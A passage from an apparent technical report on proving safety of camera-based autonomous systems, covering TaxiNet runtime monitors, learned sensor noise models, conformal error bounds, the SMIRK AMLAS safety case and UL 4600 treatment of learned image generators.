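(4) If M₁ satisfies P whenever the estimates satisfy A, and M₂ always produces estimates that satisfy A, the whole system satisfies P.

Here P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and never to point more than 35° away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute A rather than guess it. The coarsest version of their model divides the aircraft's position into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the centreline, and its heading into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7°. That gives nine possible estimates, and the controller issues one of three commands for each: go straight, turn left or turn right.

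With perfect estimates, the model never violates P. The algorithm lets the estimates take any value and builds a graph of everything that can happen. From each violation, it works backwards through the steps that the network can't influence, such as the aircraft's movement after a command, until it reaches the estimate that led there. It forbids that estimate in that situation. The remaining sequences of estimates make up the weakest assumption. A network keeps the model aircraft safe exactly when it produces only these sequences.

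Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine estimates lead to one: the true estimate, "right of centre, pointing straight" and "central, pointing right". The network can therefore safely misjudge the position or the heading by one step, but not both. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract such rules for each situation. A tester can check them on single labelled images, and the project's industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for the network. The rules are more useful than a general accuracy target because they allow errors that don't affect safety.

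The calculation is fast because it doesn't involve the network. The coarse model has 99 states and yields an assumption with 7 states in under a tenth of a second. With 101 position bands instead of three, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

### The condition as a runtime monitor

The second half of (4) remains open because nobody can prove that the camera and network always satisfy A. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking A during operation. A monitor checks each estimate before the controller acts on it and aborts if the estimate would violate A. Because the aircraft doesn't know its true position, they derive a stricter version of A that refers only to estimates.

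The monitor can judge an estimate because, provided the model is right, it can work out the aircraft's position by dead reckoning from the starting point and the commands so far. The model aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and each command moves it in exactly one way. From that start it can reach seven of the nine combinations of position and heading, and the monitor has one state for each of these.

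The guarantee therefore needs no assumptions about images, but it relies heavily on assumptions about how the aircraft moves. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or a slippery surface would make the position tracked by the monitor drift from the true one, and nothing in the monitor would correct the error. Păsăreanu and colleagues confirmed with a model checker that the monitored system never violates P, but their check modeled the aircraft's motion with the same rules the monitor uses.

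Conventional safety monitors avoid this problem by inferring the state from redundant sensors, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains. The aircraft's monitor might use satellite positioning, whose accuracy would need its own evidence. A monitor could instead read the camera images. According to *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), it must then infer distances and speeds from pixels and allow for its own prediction error, which brings back the original problem.

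Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimated how often the network would break the condition, because a monitor that aborts constantly is safe but useless. They took the network's error rates from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), which reports how often TaxiNet gave each estimate for each true state on 11,108 images from Boeing. When the aircraft pointed straight, for example, 67.5% of the estimates were correct, 30.4% had it pointing left and 2.1% had it pointing right.

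The probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. Applying the monitor's rules to the error rates in the paper's appendix gives about 8% within two estimates, 49% within ten and 75% within twenty. This network could hardly taxi under the coarse monitor. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next.

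### A noise model for the sensor gap

*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) still models the sensor but uses learning for only part of the model. A canonical model, taken from physics or a simulator, gives the sensor's reading under ideal conditions. A noise model, learned from real data, adds the difference between the ideal and real readings.

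Waite and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Blur and contrast changes vary slowly as the vehicle moves, and a small generative network can learn them. Other noise is abrupt. When the beam of a LiDAR, a laser range finder, glances off metal and doesn't return, the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. A continuous network could represent this jump only by also producing all the readings in between, which never occur. The researchers therefore train a classifier to predict which beams will be lost at each position, and set those beams to the maximum range.

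The main experiment by Waite and colleagues uses a tenth-scale racing car with 21 LiDAR beams. Earlier work had verified several controllers for the car in simulation, but it then crashed in a real corridor with reflective surfaces. They trained the noise model on 115 recorded runs from that corridor. They judged the model mainly by its effect on the controller, since two scans can differ in many beams and still produce the same steering. The steering error was small on average but at times reached the full range of 30°.

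They also compared how often the car completed a run safely:

| Controller | Real runs completed safely | Simulated runs with the noise model |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 80% | 88% |
| c2 | 90% | 92% |
| c3 | 90% | 98% |
| c4 | 0% | 29% |

The simulated car did better than the real one with all four controllers. Most of the differences may be due to chance, but with c4 the real car crashed in every run, while the simulated car avoided crashing in more than a quarter of its runs. In a safety case, an optimistic noise model is worse than a pessimistic one because it understates the risk of a crash.

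Waite and colleagues then proved that the car gets safely round a right-hand turn from a small range of starting positions, using controller c2, this noise model and an extra network that cleans up the scan. The classifier in the proof reproduced 87% of the scans completely. A larger one reached 100%, but the verifier could handle only networks of limited size. Both figures come from the training data, because Waite and colleagues had so few runs that they used them all for training.

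This method narrows the adequacy claim to the difference between ideal and real readings, which may be easier to learn and test. A project that moves to a new site can also keep the canonical model and replace only the noise model. The adequacy claim is still needed, because the proof covers only the readings that the combined model can produce. For the racing car, there is little evidence for the narrower claim.

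### Bounding the error from data

Researchers can also drop the sensor model and bound the error of the estimates directly. A perception contract does this by specifying which estimates the proof allows for each state of the vehicle. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as an over-approximation of the perception module over at least part of the relevant environments. Researchers have built such contracts for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove, for instance, that a car stays in its lane. The proof is rigorous, but testing is needed to assess whether the real module satisfies the contract.

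Conformal prediction attaches a probability to the bound. The previous section applied it to the distance between two trajectories. Here the engineer applies the same formula to the largest perception error in each run, so that the largest error in a new run exceeds the bound with probability at most α.

The only condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs would not change their joint probability. The new run's largest error is then equally likely to take any rank among those of all the runs, so it is seldom the highest. This reasoning does not depend on how the camera or the network works.

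Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, chose this method partly because they consider it an open question whether generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment. They noticed that perception error depends heavily on where the vehicle is, so a single bound for all states is needlessly loose. They divide the state space into regions, compute a bound for each and split α among the regions. A verifier then treats the bounds as worst-case errors and computes every state the system can reach.

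They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network estimates the car's position from 400-by-600-pixel images that they blurred. They used 500 of the 4,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With an α of 5% split into seven equal shares, each region gets about 0.7%. If all 1,500 runs pass through a region, its bound is therefore the tenth-largest error.

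In the test, 95.2% of runs stayed within the bounds, against a target of 95%. The reachable sets were about 21% smaller than those from the best competing method, which varies the bound over time instead of over states. Verification took 256 hours, compared with 48.

The guarantee covers a whole run of 90 steps, which is more useful than a bound on single images. But it still allows one run in twenty to exceed the bounds, and dividing the state space increases the number of runs needed to meet a stricter target. For a failure probability of one in a million, splitting that probability equally among seven regions raises the requirement from about a million runs to about seven million through each region.

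### Representative data, stable conditions and time to stop

A bound that comes from data holds only for conditions like those in the data. For example, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided a set of taxiway images into bright and dark ones. The TaxiNet network classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

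They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 time steps, assuming it probably starts on the line and pointing straight. The worst-case probability was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. The pooled data gave 30.7%, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for dusk. A conformal bound from mixed data has the same weakness, because its failures may all occur in the dark runs.

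The derived condition on the estimates is more robust here because it doesn't rely on the images. Darkness makes the monitor abort more often but doesn't invalidate the proof. However, Watson and colleagues point out that once the network breaks a contract, the contract can't be used to determine how unsafe the system is.

Conditions must also stay the same after the engineer has collected the data. Geng and colleagues describe their blurred images as a distribution shift because the network had not been trained on blur. But they also used blurred images to set their bounds, so those runs and the test runs came from the same conditions. Blur that first appeared after they had set the bounds would void the guarantee. A new controller might also void it, because the car would pass through different states. Indicators collected from a fleet could reveal such a change, but only after vehicles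 had encountered it.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a check before deployment. They build a model that gives, for each state, a range for the probability of each estimate. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within those ranges.

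In a simulated navigation task, this confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for new data from the original conditions and zero in all ten shifted environments. But these shifts were large enough to cut the success rate from 100% to 50.5% or less. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which a project team would most need help detecting, because they couldn't label them conclusively. The reported confidence is also a median over states, so an environment could pass even if the network behaves differently in many of its states.

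A monitor must also act early enough. In the assumption-generation model, an abort ends the run at once, but a real aircraft moving at 5 m/s and braking at, say, 2 m/s² needs another 6.25 m to stop. If it points 30° outwards, it moves about 3.1 m sideways in that distance. An aircraft 6 m from the centreline when the monitor intervened would stop more than 9 m out, beyond the 8 m limit, although the monitor had done exactly what the proof required. The derivation would have to include braking, which would rule out some estimates earlier.

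The earlier TaxiNet study adds a guard that checks each image, reads the camera again if the check fails, and aborts after a set number of failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur only about 0.6% of the time, but they can be correlated because low sun can last for the whole length of a taxiway. The aircraft also keeps moving during each new reading.

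Some of these methods could be combined, for example by using a conformal bound to set a monitor's threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime safety limits where nobody can fully verify the perception component, and accepts that some of the numbers may have to come from test data. It also warns that calibration doesn't turn an empirical threshold into a formal guarantee.

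### What a generator still offers

Generators are still useful because a failed proof over one supplies an image that causes the error. When assumption generation finds a problem, it returns only a sequence of estimates, such as "central, pointing straight" while the aircraft is well to the right. An engineer can see from this which mistake is dangerous, but not what kind of image would cause it. A conformal bound gives the size of the errors and, at best, where they occur.

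If a generator has meaningful inputs, such as the sun's altitude in the braking task, those inputs also show which conditions it covers. In a second experiment, on Mountain Car, Waite and colleagues verified the controller for image contrast between 0.3 and 2 times normal. A conformal guarantee has no such range, because it applies to runs like those in the calibration data, and only the data itself fully describes those runs. If nobody recorded the light or the weather, a reviewer can't tell whether the guarantee covers dusk.

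A project can use a generator for these purposes without making its safety proof depend on it. The proof would depend instead on the derived condition, which a monitor would enforce, and the generator would help engineers search for images on which the network breaks that condition. The search could also replace a fixed accuracy limit with the more tolerant rules from assumption generation, so that it reports only errors that endanger the aircraft. If the generator's coverage had a gap, engineers would miss some faults and the monitor would intervene more often than they expected, but the proof would still hold.

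## An AMLAS safety case for pedestrian braking built on simulated images

Whichever proof a project chooses, the project has to connect it to the claim that the vehicle is safe, in steps an assessor can examine. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a method for doing this for a single machine-learned component, such as a pedestrian detector. The method, from the University of York, produces a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation.

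SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, has a complete, public AMLAS safety case. All of SMIRK's training and test images come from a driving simulator. The safety case uses no proof, but the developers also had to decide which claims artificial images can support, and their published counts give some idea of what can go wrong.

### From a vehicle requirement to a deployed model

AMLAS has six stages. Each stage ends with a pattern, a GSN argument with blanks that the project fills in with its own claims and documents. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a camera-based stop sign detector.

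Stage 1 sets out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. For example, the detector must correctly locate any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The case's top claim is that the component meets such requirements in its defined environment. The case assumes that these are the right requirements, because the argument for them belongs to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

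Stage 2 translates the requirements into terms a developer can test. In the example, the detector must achieve a mean average precision (a standard score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections) of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The pattern calls for one argument that the translation preserves the original intent and another that the model meets the translated requirements.

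Stage 3 covers the data. Stage 4 covers training, and the project keeps a log of its reasons for choosing the type of model, its parameters and the development process. In Stage 5, the project verifies the finished model by testing, formal proof or both. In Stage 6, the project argues that the model still meets its requirements once it runs on the vehicle's hardware and receives input from the vehicle's sensors.

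The 2025 version of AMLAS keeps the six stages and mainly changes the last one. In 2021, Stage 6 covered integrating the model, testing the integration and writing the argument, with a log of expected faulty outputs. It now starts with a log of deployment assumptions, including the distribution of inputs the model is likely to receive. The argument also includes a claim that the project will manage any violation of these assumptions for as long as the component is in use. This helps with a conditional certificate, because the adequacy claim is an assumption about that distribution and now has an obvious place in the documents.

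### What AMLAS requires of the data

A project must set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of its data. Relevant data match the environment where the component will work. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. Accuracy mostly concerns labels, and balance concerns the number of samples in each class.

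Completeness means the data cover the variation listed in Stage 2. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Few projects could collect data for all of them, but by counting the data for each one, a project can find the gaps, and it has to explain why each is acceptable.

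The guidance has two notes on simulators. One says that a simulator might need its own assurance or approval process, like the qualification of software tools in aviation. The other requires the project to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and show that they don't matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues don't specify how to show that the gaps don't matter, which is the hardest part.

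The data must form three separate sets. Developers train the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. They never see the verification data, which the project uses only after they consider the model ready for release. If they saw an image on which the model fails, they could train it to handle that image without fixing the wider fault. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. How independent they must be from the developers depends on how critical the model is, and they can belong to a separate team or organization.

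Paterson and colleagues add that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and will tend to over-represent difficult cases. This is sensible for finding faults, but the failure rate measured on such data is not the failure rate in use. Estimates of ε, the probability that a real image lies too far from every generated one, have the same problem. Estimating ε requires a separate sample drawn according to the operational profile, or at least weights that restore the right proportions.

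### SMIRK's road and its pedestrians

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. They published the code, 185 GB of data and all 34 documents that AMLAS called for at the time. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists SMIRK among the example use cases on the method's home page, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

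The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings and green fields on either side. It is daytime, the weather is clear and the sun is overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

A radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. YOLOv5s, a widely used object detector with about 7.5 million parameters, then searches the latest camera image for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues trained it from scratch for this task. If it finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object looks like the training data. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the object to 1,024 numbers and reconstructs it from them. It was trained on the same images as the detector, so it should reconstruct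 familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the reconstruction's mean squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and doesn't brake for it.

The check is meant to prevent "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues consider a missed pedestrian the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case and has almost no chance of counteracting sudden unwanted braking.

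The simulator's catalogue supplied eight pedestrian figures and five plain shapes. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances, and each shape in 20. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes, a businessman and a cylinder. The internal test data contained a sphere, a cone and two other pedestrian figures. The 208,884 verification images contained a businesswoman, a child, a male road worker, a cube and a pyramid. Different companies led the detector's training and its verification.

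### The cost of the out-of-distribution check

The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

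The detector alone produced too many false detections. The check fixed this but made misses at close range about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, and it does meet the limits in the table. However, their specification sets a stricter limit for the last row, allowing at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have two or more misses. With the check, 2.3% do, so the component doesn't meet that limit.

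Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones. Of the correct ones, 2,546 were of the road worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The development data contained no road worker, so the check was working as designed when it treated him as unfamiliar, but the car must still avoid hitting him. SMIRK makes such errors worse by continuing to reject an object in later frames after rejecting it once.

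The tests of the complete system gave better results. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. But 25 scenarios are too few to rule out a problem that affects a few percent of frames.

### Negative examples and the world outside the simulator

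For an object detector, anything in an image that isn't a pedestrian is a negative example. A camera on a real road records many of these, such as gateposts, deer, shadows and road signs, but a simulated scene contains only what someone has added. Borg and colleagues report that their scenes hardly varied apart from the moving clouds. Only 0.23% of the development images contained a cylinder, but without those images the detector could not learn to distinguish pedestrians from plain shapes. They conclude that simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, and that how to specify requirements for such examples remains an open question.

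This makes the very low rate of false detections much less reassuring. With the check in place, SMIRK rejected all four kinds of test shape, and most of the remaining false detections were distant children with badly placed boxes. But even if the four shapes were a random sample of the kinds of object found beside a road, rejecting all four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing on about half of those kinds. And they aren't a random sample, because a pyramid looks much less like a person than a scarecrow does.

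A learned generator has the same difficulty. A few numbers can describe one pedestrian's position, pose and clothing, so a proof that the car brakes for pedestrians is at least conceivable. A proof that it never brakes when no pedestrian is there (ghost braking) would have to cover everything that isn't a pedestrian, which no short list of numbers can describe. A certificate over generated images is therefore better suited to ruling out missed pedestrians than ghost braking, and a safety case that needs both claims will probably have to support the second by other means.

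The safety case covers very little outside the simulator. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They treat the simulator as the operating environment, so the gap between simulation and reality does not arise. They could check the relevance of their data by reviewing the scripts that generated it and a sample of the images. The simulator's catalogue determined the pedestrian population, which included no girls or female road workers.

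Borg and others have not systematically analysed how the safety case would transfer to a real car. They expect the requirements to carry over and the most change to come in the data and deployment stages, where a real camera would replace the simulated one. Results may not even transfer between simulators. In earlier work, Borg and others ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and found considerable differences.

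### Where a certificate fits into AMLAS

The SMIRK case relies on testing because Borg and colleagues considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as YOLOv5. AMLAS allows both testing and formal verification. If a project uses a proof, the Stage 5 pattern includes claim G5.4, that formal verification demonstrates the specified properties. The claims beneath it are that the proof succeeded (G5.7) and that the formal model sufficiently represents the learned network and its operating environment (G5.8). A separate justification explains why the formal properties capture the intent of the safety requirement.

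Hawkins and colleagues are sceptical of local robustness proofs because a user can learn little from them about how the network performs in rain. They want results expressed in terms that are meaningful in operation. A generator whose inputs are distances, angles or the height of the sun meets this objection.

The 2025 paper comes closest to a conditional certificate in its treatment of fog. The team builds a mathematical model that adds fog to an image, connects it to the network and proves, for each image in the verification set, that no fog below a certain level causes a misclassification. If this level is higher than the car will meet in use, the team can argue that the network is robust to fog. The scenes come from the verification set, so the model only has to represent the fog. The argument still depends on the model's fog looking like real fog, and the example gives no evidence that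 it does.

That evidence belongs under G5.8. AMLAS rightly makes the claim a goal but explicitly leaves the argument beneath it undeveloped. For a certificate over generated images, developing that argument is nearly all of the remaining work.

### An argument fragment for the taxiing proof

The constructed fragment below shows how a project could fill this gap for the aircraft taxiing system. It is not part of AMLAS.

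The taxiing property concerns the aircraft's position, so as it stands it doesn't fit into Stage 5, which concerns the network. But a project can separate the steering intervals, which the verifier computes for each cell, from the reachability analysis that uses them. The intervals can then serve as the safety requirement on the network, and the reachability analysis belongs in Stage 2, as evidence that meeting this requirement keeps the aircraft on the runway.

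| Element | Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | An aircraft that starts in a safe cell stays within 10 m of the centreline for a whole 200 m crossing, except with probability at most δ | Shown only for generated images |
| Sufficiency of the requirement | If the steering always stays within the current cell's interval, the aircraft stays on the runway | Reachability analysis, given the equations of motion |
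| Verification claim | In a crossing with the real camera, the steering stays within the intervals, except with probability at most δ | None |
| Proof | Every image within distance r of a generated image for the same state leads to steering within the interval | Proved for r = 0 |
| Environmental assumption, drawn as a goal | In a crossing, every camera image lies within r of a generated image for the same state, except with probability at most δ | None for a real camera |
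| Coverage | Fresh crossings with the real camera support this value of δ, overall and in each listed condition | Recall on training images and average errors on held-out ones, all from a simulator |
| Realism | The team excluded generator inputs and dismissed counterexamples only with evidence that the camera could not take such images | Latent range reduced after artefacts appeared |
| Label correctness | Recorded positions and headings are accurate to within a stated error, which the intervals allow for | Available in the simulator, not tested on an aircraft |
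| Change control | A change to the network, generator, camera or runway suspends the certificate until the team has renewed the affected evidence | None |

As with a single image, the top claim follows deductively from the proof and the environmental assumption. The aircraft can leave the runway only if at least one image in the crossing is too far from the generated set, which happens with probability at most δ.

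The coverage evidence is easier to interpret if the probability is bounded for a whole crossing rather than for each image. Images from one crossing resemble each other, so they don't count as independent samples, but separate crossings can. If every image in 300 independent crossings lies within r of a suitable generated one, δ is below 1% with 95% confidence, though 1% is still a very weak claim for an aircraft. At one control image a second, this takes about 12,000 images. Crossings on the same sunny afternoon would not be usefully independent, so the team needs to spread them over the days, hours and weather in which the aircraft will operate.

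SMIRK's autoencoder shows why the coverage claim should also cover each condition separately. The half of the network that turns the 1,024 numbers back into an image is a generator, and the reconstruction error puts an upper limit on the distance between a real input and the generator's closest output. Checking this error is therefore a rough coverage test that runs while the car drives. The check rejected 0.02% of the correct detections of the businesswoman, 0.3% of those of the child and 3.8% of those of the road worker, so the 1.4% average describes none of them well. SMIRK keeps rejecting an object after first rejecting it, which may have inflated these rates, but this is unlikely to explain an almost 200-fold difference between two pedestrians who were both absent from the training data.

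The safety case includes the realism claim, even though extra images don't make a proof unsound, because a team under pressure to complete a proof can always decide that an inconvenient image is unrealistic. If a counterexample shows a blurred centreline, someone should have to check whether the camera ever produces one before anyone narrows the generator's range.

The safety case needs a separate claim that the labels are correct. If the generator's image for "3 metres left" really shows the view from 3.5 metres, the proof is about the wrong answer. A simulator reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Borg and colleagues describe a case where a single stray pixel probably made the simulator's "true" box around a pedestrian far too large. On an aircraft, the recorded position would come from surveying or satellite navigation, whose errors could easily exceed the 0.17 metre width of a cell.

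Change control has to include changes that look purely technical. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's software stores the network's weights at lower precision than the development software does, so Paterson and colleagues repeat the verification activities on the vehicle's hardware. A project with a certificate would also have to repeat the proof for the rounded weights, because the original proof concerns a slightly different network.

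### Gaps shared by the generator and the network

The fragment can still fail if the generator and the perception network were trained on the same images, as they were in the lane-marking study. If none of those images show a low sun, the network may fail in that condition, but the verifier won't find the failure because the generator produces no such images. Coverage will still look excellent if the team measures it on images held back from the same collection, because those also lack a low sun. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, like that of two backup pumps that share a power supply.

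A little arithmetic shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Let q be the share of real images taken under the missing condition. Let ε₁ be the probability that an image lies too far from the generated set under the conditions in the data, and ε₂ the same probability under the missing condition. The true value is then

ε = (1 − q) ε₁ + q ε₂

If the generator can't produce the missing condition, ε₂ is close to 1. With q at 2% and ε₁ at 0.1%, ε is about 2.1%, roughly twenty times the figure the team measured. A million more images from the same collection would make the estimate of ε₁ more precise but would not reduce the error.

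The theorem assumes that the network fails on every image outside the covered set, so its bound holds if the team measures ε on a fair sample of real images. The danger is that a team will try to tighten the bound by arguing that the network is usually right on uncovered images too. Suppose 2% of real images are uncovered and the network is wrong on 1% of all images. If errors were unrelated to coverage, only 0.02% of images would be both uncovered and wrong. If all the errors occur in low sun and the generator can't produce low sun, the figure is 1%, fifty times higher.

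A gap in shared training data doesn't always affect both networks equally. SMIRK's detector and autoencoder were trained on the same images, none of which showed a road worker. When tested on one, the detector missed him in fewer than 0.1% of images, but the autoencoder rejected him far more often. The detector had learned something general about the shape of a person. A perception network may likewise handle a condition that its generator can't produce. The certificate would provide no evidence of this, so the team would have to test for it.

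The usual rule against sharing images between data sets is too weak to prevent the problem. SMIRK followed it carefully, with different figures in each set and a different company in charge of verification, but all three sets show the same simulated road under the same overhead sun. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, extends independence to the sources of the data and the methods of collecting it, as Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*. They list taking all the data from identical environments, such as the same streets in the same weather, as a common violation. By that standard, SMIRK's data sets are hardly independent.

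For a conditional certificate, the most effective remedy is probably to make the verification team responsible for the generator. AMLAS already requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development, and the generator is part of verification. If the team trains the generator on images it has collected itself to find conditions the developers overlooked, the generator can produce images unlike any the network has seen, and the proof may then fail where the network is weak.

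The team should also draw up its list of conditions from the ODD before looking at any data. If "sun below ten degrees" is on the list and no images match it, the team can see a gap that neither network could have revealed. The list will still omit any condition that nobody thought of, which is one reason to collect some of the images by operating the camera in ordinary service.

The safety case needs more data than AMLAS's three sets provide. The project can't measure the generator's coverage with the images used to train it, so it needs one collection for each purpose, both separate from the data used to develop the perception network. The coverage collection must also follow the operational profile, whereas the team will want the generator's training set to include many rare and difficult conditions.

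## UL 4600: the generator as tool, evidence source and monitored assumption

A coverage collection contains camera data recorded before release, but roads change afterwards. UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires the developer to write a safety case and keep measuring whether its claims still hold. The standard's requirements cover simulation, data and tools in general, so developers have to work out how they apply to a learned generator.

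### Prompts instead of a pass mark

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was a principal contributor. The third and current edition added trucks to the scope, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

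UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, rather than setting pass-or-fail tests such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, describe the standard's core as chapters 5 to 17, which consist of numbered clauses. Each clause has "prompt elements", which the standard classes as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or pitfall.

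In the scope statement of the third edition, UL (2023) asks the developer to consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, but doesn't require the vehicle to cope with everything in the prompts. The developer may exclude a condition from the ODD, but then has to argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. A car that isn't meant to drive in snow still needs a safe response to unforecast snow, and its developer needs evidence that such snow is rare where the car drives. By the same reasoning, a team that removes low sun from a generator's range because the images look poor should have to show what other evidence covers it.

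The standard is voluntary. Edge Case Research (2020), which developed it with Underwriters Laboratories, listed Aurora, Argo AI, Baidu, Nissan, Uber's self-driving unit and three insurers among the standard's supporters. Ratiu and two co-authors work at Volkswagen companies, and their 2026 paper, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, combines it with a newer standard on the design and validation of automated driving. Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that a developer doesn't have to show its safety case to anyone outside the company, so it is harder to tell how closely any company conforms.

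### Evidence from a simulated camera

The scope of UL 4600 includes the effects of "potentially imprecise, inaccurate, or incomplete simulation models". A generator can be imprecise (blurred images), inaccurate (wrong labels) or incomplete (missing conditions), and a safety case that follows the standard would have to address each fault separately.

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test results have value in a safety case only if someone has validated the tools and models behind them, including the sensor models. If this validation is not documented, the project has to do it itself. In that case, a team that downloads a trained generator has to validate it.

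That work should produce a list of conditions rather than a general approval. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) defines a model's validity domain as the operating conditions in which it is sufficiently valid. For a generator, these are the conditions for which the team has coverage evidence. If the ODD includes rain and the validity domain doesn't, the certificate gives no support in rain.

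Validation for one purpose may also provide no evidence for another. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, permits idealised perception. A simulator could satisfy such a protocol without producing realistic camera images, so its approval would not be evidence that a generator trained on those images is adequate. The survey also warns against treating results as independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors. This applies to a proof over a generator and a test campaign in the simulator that supplied its training images, because both inherit the simulator's errors.

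The scope also covers biased training and validation data. A generator's training images count as both, because they train a model whose output then serves as evidence. The team has to examine these images for bias even if it has already examined the perception network's data.

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), clause 8.4.1 of the December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600 requires at least the rates of missed objects and false detections to support the claim that perception works acceptably. A conditional certificate could only supplement these rates, because even with an adequacy claim it gives an upper bound rather than a measured rate.

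### The generator as a software tool

UL 4600 covers tool qualification but leaves the method to other standards. For road vehicles, the method usually comes from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, whose part 8, clause 11, deals with confidence in software tools. Validas says in *Digital Twin Qualification* that ISO 21448, the companion standard on the limits of sensors and algorithms, assumes that projects apply this clause to their verification tools. Validas sells tool qualification and so benefits from a broad reading, but the reading seems right for a simulator whose results replace road tests.

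Under ISO 26262, a project team first assesses whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected, and then how likely the team is to notice the fault. A gap in the generator's coverage can hide a dangerous error without any sign in the verifier's output, so a generator with no separate check would fall into the most demanding of the standard's three confidence levels. Measuring coverage on fresh images improves the chance of noticing the fault, so it can justify a lower level.

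Qualification itself fits a generator less well. One accepted method is to validate the tool against its specified requirements. A compiler can be checked against a language definition, and the verifier against a mathematical definition of a correct proof, but no comparable specification exists for "images that the camera will deliver". A team can qualify the generator's software by showing that version 2.1 produces the same images on every machine, and still know nothing about its adequacy. The qualification file should therefore refer to the adequacy claim in the safety case and not imply that qualification settles it.

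### Safety performance indicators

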